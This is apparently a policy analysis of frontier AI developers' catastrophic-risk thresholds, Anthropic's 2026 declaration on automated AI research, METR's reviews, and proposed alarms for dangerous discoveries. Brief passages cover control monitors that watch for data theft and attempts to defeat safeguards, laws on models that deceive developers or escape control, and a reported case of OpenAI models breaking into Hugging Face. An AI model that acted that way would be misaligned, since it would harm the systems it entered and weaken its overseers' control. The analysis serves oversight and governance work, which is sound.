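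| OpenAI | Hacking | High: automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards against theft, misuse and misbehaviour |
| OpenAI | Hacking | Critical: exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems, or invent new attack strategies | Halt, as above |
| Google DeepMind | New weapons | No separate level from known weapons | Security measures, and a safety review before release |
| Google DeepMind | Automated research | Accelerate or automate AI research | The same, with a review before large-scale internal use too |
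| Google DeepMind | Hacking | Give enough help with major attacks to cause severe extra harm | Security measures, and a safety review before release |
| Amazon | New weapons | No separate level from known weapons | No release without adequate safeguards |
| Amazon | Automated research | Replace human AI researchers | No release without adequate safeguards |
| Amazon | Hacking | Give material help with sophisticated attacks | No release without adequate safeguards |

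All four developers have a threshold for automated AI research, but none has a working test for automated research in any other field. Three of the four cover hacking.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's, which are thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

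The law also requires the harm to come about in one of three ways. The model has to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A new biological weapon would therefore count, but a new way to track submarines would not, however many people died in the war that followed. A cyberattack that a person closely directed with a model's help would not count either. The law also covers only foreseeable risks, so it leaves out discoveries that would surprise everyone.

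Developers must also report serious incidents to California within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents generally involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer or escapes its control. If a researcher uses a model to make a dangerous discovery and keeps it secret, no such incident has occurred. A more useful rule for discoveries requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to risks before a model is released, but only to the kinds of risk the law lists.

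The European Union's code of practice is slightly broader. Developers that sign it agree to assess four risks: weapons of the same kinds, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other risks to public health, safety or society as a whole, and to consider whether a model can automate AI research. A developer that found its model was unexpectedly good at inventing another sort of weapon would therefore have a reason to assess the danger. The code doesn't set a threshold for such a case, so the developer would have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

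Legal requirements can restore a risk that a company has dropped from its voluntary rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk it stopped tracking in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, addresses the law's definition of catastrophic risk in documents separate from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so the policy's omission of hacking doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores hacking when it complies with the law.

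### Inventions that no list includes

Whether a dangerous invention triggers a response depends heavily on its field. If an AI system found a cheap way to enrich uranium without a large plant, that could be as close to Bostrom's easy nukes as physics allows. The discovery would fall outside the chemical and biological weapons categories in Anthropic's policy. It would belong to two of the policy's "key domains", energy and weapons development, but Anthropic doesn't test for either. OpenAI has nuclear weapons on its waiting list and suggests strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. Its framework doesn't cover a new method of tracking submarines.

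The uranium method would meet four of OpenAI's five criteria. It would be severe, new and very hard to remedy, and it has an obvious path to harm. The fifth criterion, measurability, is the problem. To test whether a model could invent such a method, somebody would need problems of similar difficulty that experts have solved but whose answers the model has never seen. Some of the best examples would be classified, a complication OpenAI mentions.

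An invention that nobody has imagined fails two of the five criteria, because nobody could describe its path to harm or design a test for it. It fails them even though its harm might be more severe, newer and harder to remedy than that of anything on the list. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the same framework that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". It gave this as a reason to prepare stronger safeguards, but the safeguards it described were for biology, chemistry, hacking and AI research.

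### Why developers want a threat model and a test

Developers have good reasons for focusing only on dangers they can describe and measure. A threat model, an account of who could cause harm and how, determines which safeguards to build. Engineers can train a filter to block questions about growing a dangerous virus, but not an idea that nobody has had. A test of the model's abilities then determines when the safeguards become necessary. Without one, staff who disagreed about releasing a model would have no accepted way to settle the argument.

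A threshold without a test might also trigger constantly. If OpenAI had to halt whenever a model made a new scientific discovery, its release of 6 October would have triggered the rule up to 372 times, and none of those results gave anyone a practical way to cause mass harm. After a few false alarms, staff would probably start to ignore the rule or look for ways around it.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on other computers. Anthropic later said it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. By October 2024, it had decided that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation.

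That experience supports the case for a threat model, but it also suggests an easier way to deal with dangers that developers can't yet describe, which is to set a checkpoint that leads to a closer look. Such a checkpoint can be less precise than a rule that stops a company's work, because a false alarm only wastes some testing. Without one, a developer may not learn that a danger is real until the discovery has been made.

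Requiring a good test also has a drawback, because developers then watch the dangers that are easiest to measure. How easy a danger is to measure has little to do with how many people it could kill. When Anthropic switched from fixed tests to a general argument that a model is safe, one reason it gave was that "predefined tests may miss emerging risks".

Some existing rules depend on a model's general characteristics or how people use it, rather than on one field. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any model it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, not only AI research. If Anthropic concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misbehaviour than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That is quick for a company report but slow compared with the research. The Claude agents that found the CRISPR-like system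 took 21 hours, so the same team could run 34 searches of that length in 30 days.

For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI likewise monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, whatever the subject, so a model with an unexpected ability in physics or materials science would still be covered. But the monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that finds a cheap way to enrich uranium at a researcher's request is doing none of these things, so the monitors would have no reason to raise an alert.

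## What happened when a threshold for automated research was put to use?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It had spent two years defining, testing and redefining that threshold, and an outside evaluator had checked some of the work. The threshold was hard to apply even in AI research, which should be the easiest field for Anthropic to assess.

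### Why AI research stands for other fields

The threshold covers several fields, but Anthropic tests only AI research. It expects faster AI research to speed up all the other dangers, and in 2024 it suggested that the threshold might also give early warning of automated research in other fields. By February 2026, it was calling AI research its "early proxy".

The proxy gives early warning only if AI automates AI research first. METR says in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this order is probably right but that Anthropic never argued for it. METR wanted evidence such as comparisons of AI with human experts in several sciences, or accounts from specialists who had tried to automate their own work. It didn't look into the question deeply because it lacks expertise in fields such as weapons and hacking.

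### The two tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, AI systems that did the same work for $4 billion would count.

The other test, which concerns the pace of progress, has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest it recorded over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. And it must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than from hiring or extra computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

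Anthropic illustrates doubling the pace of progress with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

### Why doubling productivity is not enough

If computing power still triples each year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold to reach an 81-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers must do three years' work on algorithms in one.

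Researchers working three times as fast would not triple the pace of improvement in algorithms, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally. In this model, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

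If each researcher became only twice as productive, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms would become about 4.7 times as efficient in a year, and the total gain would be about 14-fold, which is only 1.2 times the old pace.

These figures depend heavily on how much weight the model gives labour relative to computing power. Tripling the pace would take about five times the labour if labour had twice the weight of computing power, and 27 times if it had half the weight. Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain.

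### How the definition changed

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and another for dramatically faster progress. Version 3.4 has no separate entry-level threshold, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that this was unclear, Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress. In Cotra's model, this change raises the requirement from twice the labour to roughly ten times.

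In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI doubled the speed of progress but a chip shortage cancelled out the gain. Its reason was that progress might continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, but it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

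Each revision has a sensible explanation but also ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner. The July version took effect only a week before the cut-off date for the company's next risk assessment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. His broader objection is that he would expect any leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore the result, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He thinks companies should sometimes keep a promise they have come to regard as mistaken, even when doing so hurts them. He also says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release.

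### A survey of sixteen people

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be "far from" fully automating research in the key fields and rated the risk of catastrophe from such automation "very low". But on most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work independently, models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal further progress, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

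METR found serious problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them to change their answers, but it warned that following up only with people who saw more risk could bias the result. The survey's wording, which referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", might also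 have biased it.

METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction.

In its May review, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The outside evidence was available because Anthropic had released the model, and a reviewer would have much less evidence about a model kept inside the company.

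The review was also out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic already had the much more capable Mythos Preview, to which METR's conclusions did not apply.

### The August report

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered its models as of 15 July. By then the company's best task-based tests had saturated as well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems.

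The report also described Model 2, which Anthropic intended to use only internally. Mowshowitz notes that on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on Anthropic's index of general ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 many general skills because it didn't need them. If so, a specialised model could speed up research considerably while barely affecting the index Anthropic uses to measure the pace of progress.

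In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

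The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so a sharp cut-off at 2 leaves the company plenty of room to choose either answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

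That review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off date. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, the public waited for an outside opinion while the company made progress that would once have taken it more than seven months.

### METR's November estimate

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

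Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits that the finding covered only well-specified tasks. It's unclear whether the company is also improving its models twice as fast on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

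The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The estimate changes considerably with the method:

| How the pace was estimated | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |

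The unreleased models make it much less plausible that Mythos Preview was a one-off leap and that the underlying pace had not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that view, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

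METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

In informal polls, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but the agreement could be a coincidence, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

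Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. After reading it alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed its threshold. The published figures don't establish whether it had. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. AI therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than the doubling the policy requires. But with a pace of 2.8, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 2.1.

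### Evidence that outsiders could not see

Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but they may also serve the purpose of the threshold, since competitors could use Anthropic's best methods for speeding up AI research to reach the same danger sooner.

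METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, as agreeing that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand to see the full assessment.

METR had at least gained more independence by November. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a different part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic had the same right over that review. Anthropic did not veto or redact either one. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR controlled its conclusions and could tell readers when a redaction affected those conclusions.

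### The declaration

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the prospectus on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new version, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on observations of current ones.

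A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the technical report for its newly released Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go.

Counting expected progress is useful in an early-warning rule, because a company that waits for proof may have too little time left to respond. But outsiders can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have struggled to show that Anthropic had broken its policy if it had waited another three months to declare the threshold met.

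Anthropic's motives are also hard to judge. A company can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus, which is a reason to take the declaration seriously, but the same threat gives Anthropic a reason to disclose a possible risk early. Some investors may also regard faster research as good news.

### What the company had to do

Anthropic had begun some of its planned response before it declared the threshold met, reporting in April that it had launched its ambitious security projects. It also plans to make its staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than all participants in its public reward programme combined, and to publish its progress on such measures.

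The policy also requires at least one independent reviewer to see the full risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic may withhold from the reviewer only what it must for legal reasons. It asks the reviewer to publish an opinion within 30 days, and the reviewer may criticise the company freely as long as they reveal no confidential information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

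It's unclear whether the November declaration triggers this requirement, because the rule applies to individual models and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold. The company could therefore say that its research has met the threshold but none of its models has. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

The threshold is not a break-glass threshold, because Anthropic did not have to stop training, withhold a model, alert a government or publish the evidence behind its decision, and its two promises to delay development seem unlikely to apply. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which is hard to claim when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety.

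### Applying the same approach to other sciences

Measurement is getting harder even in AI research, as METR's staff wrote on 20 November in a post about public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Anthropic can replace a saturated test with a harder one and have results within days or weeks, whereas a virology laboratory might need months for each realistic test.

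A test based on the pace of progress also needs a reliable record of how fast a field moved before AI. AI researchers have benchmark scores for several generations of models. Nobody appears to have a comparable public index for submarine detection or uranium enrichment, and much of the information needed for one would be classified.

More importantly, a doubling of the pace is the wrong sign to look for when a single result could be catastrophic. Suppose researchers in a field make ten useful discoveries a year, and AI helps them make an eleventh, which is a cheap way to enrich uranium. The pace has risen by only 10%, well short of the doubling threshold. AI also hasn't met the first test, replacing the whole research staff, because the human researchers still do most of the work.

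Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and McCandlish make the final decision on whether the company is handling a risk adequately. If a model produced a surprising result about sonar, they and their colleagues might not recognise its importance, and the naval experts who would might never see it.

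## How could a break-glass threshold for discovery be defined, and what should it set off?

No developer appears to have written a break-glass threshold for scientific discovery in general. Such a threshold would have to work in fields where the developer has no in-house experts, and where one result could matter more than a thousand ordinary ones. But existing thresholds for hacking, weapons and AI research show what it would need to contain, and the events of 2026 can be used to try out several possible tests.

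### What a threshold has to state

A threshold that people could use in an emergency has to state seven things:

1. The ability that causes concern.
2. The level at which that ability becomes an emergency.
3. The test that measures it.
4. The safety margin between the alarm and the danger.
5. Who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.
6. What happens next.
7. What has to be true before the alarm ends.

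Developers usually state the ability and the level, but often loosely. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the industry's thresholds for hacking and found that many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Many also leave out whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A few developers give numbers. One threshold set by the AI company Magic is that its model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta's threshold refers to flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.

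A discovery threshold could also be measured in expert time, such as a result that ten leading specialists would need two years to reach. That time is harder to estimate for a discovery than for a software flaw, because nobody has a record of how long similar discoveries take. Forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s were wrong by at least 13 years.

Karnofsky mostly limited his list to abilities that at least some humans have, to avoid speculating about AI that can do anything. This limit also makes testing easier, because testers can compare the model with a person. He made exceptions for measurable superhuman abilities, such as how quickly a model finds valuable new software flaws. Discovery needs a similar exception, because the most dangerous inventions may be ones that no living specialist could have made.

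The safety margin allows for progress between tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, says the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If a developer tests every six months, that length could grow to about 2.8 times its current level before the next test. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete research that would take a specialist 160 hours. The alarm should then go off at about 57 hours, or the model may pass the dangerous level before the next test.

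Who decides whether a threshold has been crossed matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the company's "Critical" threshold. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Only the company could settle the matter, and it had no deadline for doing so.

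Jackson and colleagues argue that a threshold is meaningful only if it leads to a decision, such as halting development or restricting a model's release. Any such halt or restriction also needs a way to end. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Otherwise a company under commercial pressure may resume work when convenient, or a government may keep restrictions long after the danger has passed.

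### Five possible tests

Applying each test to the discoveries of 2026 can show how often it would have raised an alarm. An alarm counts as correct here if an emergency response was justified at the time, not just closer study.

Famous open problems are attractive tests because no model can have memorised the answers, and in mathematics a computer can check them. However, a threshold based on solving one would have been crossed repeatedly. In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Erdős, and AI helped solve other famous problems in September, October and November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November. Besides the Riemann proof, they include proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and solutions to smaller conjectures, some of which a 16-year-old found with her own AI system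 on a laptop.

None of these published results warranted an emergency response. Problems become famous because they are old, easy to state or connected to many others, which has little to do with how dangerous their solutions would be. A cheap way to enrich uranium would be dangerous, but finding one isn't considered a great unsolved problem. Still, the alarms would have been a good reason to test the same models in neighbouring fields. After the September proof, for example, a developer could sensibly have checked how well its models could attack widely used ciphers.

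Testing whether AI can replace scarce experts would measure the danger more directly. Karnofsky suggests a threshold for AI that could help several moderately resourced state programmes develop and use chemical or biological weapons as much as a well-funded team of top experts could have in 2023. His model for the test is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a bomb without any classified information. After about three years they had a design that would probably have worked.

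A modern version could give a safe task of similar difficulty to two groups of competent specialists, only one of which had the model. The biological version of this alarm would not have gone off in 2026, based on the public record. Anthropic and OpenAI placed their autumn models at the level for known weapons, not new ones. Those ratings were probably right, but the evidence is thin because nobody has published such a trial with experts. The cryptography version might have gone off in July, when Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK. That alarm would look right in hindsight, though it is unclear how much of the specialists' work the model replaced.

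A threshold based on a measured jump in a field's rate of progress would have been crossed in mathematics, in the discovery of software flaws and, by November, in AI research. The jumps were useful early warnings, but none was an emergency on its own. People can also argue about the measurement for a long time, as happened with Anthropic's doubling test.

The measurement is even harder in a field with few important results. Suppose a field normally produces ten a year, arriving at random. By chance alone, about 3% of six-month periods would contain ten or more, at least double the usual five. Someone who checked 20 such fields every six months for a doubling would get slightly more than one false alarm a year. If the pace in one field really did double, there would be only a 54% chance of seeing ten or more results in the first six months.

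The "Einstein Test" of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, checks whether a model can rediscover a theory from earlier knowledge. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes it as a test for general intelligence. In one version, developers train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity. In another, described in a Chinese article, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the cut-off is 1901 and the model has to produce the results Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

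A model that started from what was known in 1911 would need to discover much less to reach general relativity than one that started from what was known in 1901. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, argued that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small distances, and calculated that the Sun bends starlight, though he got only half the correct angle.

Examiners can mark this test because they know the answer, and a pass creates no new danger. But every current model's training data covers Einstein's work, so developers would have to train a new model on a much smaller collection of old texts. If it failed, the cause might only be too little training data. A pass would show that the training method can produce a model capable of finding new theories, and developers would have to assume that their latest models might be able to do so too.

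No developer has announced a pass, so this alarm would not have gone off in 2026. VentureBeat's list includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity, but it is still unconfirmed. The lack of an alarm would have been misleading, because a model can find something dangerous without overturning a whole branch of physics. AI helped find the cryptographic weaknesses without first passing a test like Einstein's.

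A government could adapt the test by using its own secrets as the answers. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) mentions that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories have classified facilities for testing AI. Such a laboratory could ask a model to improve a uranium enrichment process and compare its proposals with classified methods. This would measure the dangerous ability directly, but a successful answer would be a weapons secret, so the laboratory would have to run the model on its own isolated computers.

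The last possible threshold is a result that experts judge too dangerous to publish. The cryptographic weaknesses would have met it, and rightly, since two companies and several governments thought the details should stay secret. Using this threshold requires no theory about which abilities lead to danger. Its drawback is that the dangerous knowledge already exists by the time the threshold is met.

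A loosely worded rule would go off every day, because security researchers routinely withhold details of software flaws until a patch is ready. It might also have gone off when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment in November. A better rule would cover only results that outside experts want withheld for public safety and that nobody expects to make harmless within a few months. The judgment should come from outside experts because a company can gain publicity by withholding results. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that some researchers are wary of Anthropic's warnings, which have come as the company raised money and prepared to sell shares.

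| Test | Would it have gone off in 2026? | Would that have been right? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a famous open problem | Yes, repeatedly | No, but it was a good reason to test neighbouring fields |
| Replacing scarce experts | Apparently not in biology, possibly in cryptography by July | Probably right in both, though the evidence is thin |
| A jump in a field's rate of progress | Yes, in mathematics, software flaws and AI research | Useful as an early warning, not as an emergency |
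| Rediscovering an old theory | No | The silence would have missed the cryptographic weaknesses |
| A result too dangerous to publish | Yes, for the cryptographic weaknesses | Yes, but only after the danger existed |

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms when the ability it tests for is rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a dangerous ability, and a test correctly flags 90% of the models that have it but also flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have the ability, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of the 585 alarms are true.

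The test is still useful. Before it, each model had a 1% chance of having the ability. After an alarm the chance is 15 times higher, and after a pass it is only about 0.1%. A second test of the same accuracy would help much more, as long as its mistakes had nothing to do with those of the first:

| Models that have the ability | Chance that one alarm is true | Chance after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
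| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% |

The second alarm adds little if both tests are wrong for the same reason, for instance because the model has seen the answers to both. Requiring two alarms also misses more of the dangerous models. In the original example, one test misses 10 of the 100 models that have the ability, while a rule that requires two alarms misses 19.

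This favours a graded response, in which the developer takes cheap precautions after the first alarm and expensive ones after the second. By Karnofsky's principle, precautions should ideally reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits people lose through delay. Suppose a model that has the ability would, without precautions, have a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and that halting training for a month would cost $1 billion and halve that chance. If the alarm is true, the halt prevents $5 billion of damage on average, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a true alarm is above 20%. That chance is 15% after one alarm and 77% after two, so the halt is worthwhile only after the second.

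A cheaper step can be worthwhile after one alarm. If restricting access to the model for a week costs $10 million and prevents only 1% of the expected damage, it still saves about $15 million on average.

The balance also changes with the size of the harm. Karnofsky cites estimates that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars. If the possible damage in the example were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the halt would be worthwhile at any chance above 2%, so a single alarm would justify it even though about 85% of such alarms are false. A single alarm is also enough when waiting would make the damage permanent. If a second test takes six weeks and somebody could copy the model or publish the result tomorrow, the developer has to act on the first alarm.

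This depends on the guess that 1 model in 100 has the ability, and by the end of 2026 the share among the leading models could be far higher in some fields. Jackson and colleagues criticise yes-or-no thresholds and propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that people update as evidence arrives. The calculation here is a very small network, with a link between whether a model has the ability and what the test shows. A larger network could add expert opinion, the skill of likely attackers and the state of the defences. But for discoveries that nobody has made, most of the numbers would come from opinion, and a precise-looking 15% could hide a lot of disagreement.

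### Matching the response to the danger

Halting training keeps a model from becoming more capable, so it is most useful if the alarm goes off while the model is still within the safety margin. It does nothing about a discovery the model has already made. In that case, it would be cheaper and more effective to stop the AI agents working in that field, secure their records and limit who can read the result.

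Restricting access to the model protects against outsiders who might ask it to make the same discovery. The US government has already forced such restrictions. In the two months before late July 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted versions. Nolan says the government acted with few rules and little transparency. With a written threshold, developers would have known what would trigger the restrictions and what would end them.

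Telling a government is useful only if the message reaches someone who can act on it. Kraprayoon and colleagues propose a system with three roles. Finders, such as company staff or outside testers, notice dangerous abilities and report them. A coordinating office sorts the reports and sends each one to defenders, who can respond. If a model found a cheap way to enrich uranium, for example, the office would alert the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. That agency could work out which equipment the method needs and ask for controls on its sale before the method leaked.

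Kraprayoon and colleagues based their plan partly on the way security researchers report software flaws, and they call it a "fire alarm". The office would have 15 staff and cost $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, responsibility would pass to the President and the National Security Council. They worried that without such an office, an independent researcher might publish details of a dangerous ability online, or a company might keep quiet for fear of losing trade secrets or facing legal action. Their plan built on reporting duties in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and they had also asked Congress to make reporting compulsory.

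A government that learns of a discovery may want to use it. If an American company told officials about a new way to track submarines, the navy might be more interested in finding Russian submarines than in warning anyone. Early notice would then protect one country while making others less secure. This is a reason for the threshold to specify which allies or international bodies to tell, though few governments would agree to share a discovery like that.

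### Keeping a discovery secret

Scientists have tried to withhold dangerous results before. In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered nuclear fission, Szilard asked other physicists to keep quiet about whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases extra neutrons. If it does, a chain reaction is possible. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question in New York, reluctantly agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not agree and published its results in March and April. Within days of the April paper, German physicists wrote to two branches of their government about the possible uses of uranium.

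The physicists were better at withholding results in 1940, after the war had begun. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists tested less pure graphite, got a worse result and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But that June, American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, an important step towards plutonium, and British colleagues protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to review sensitive papers, and journals agreed to hold them back.

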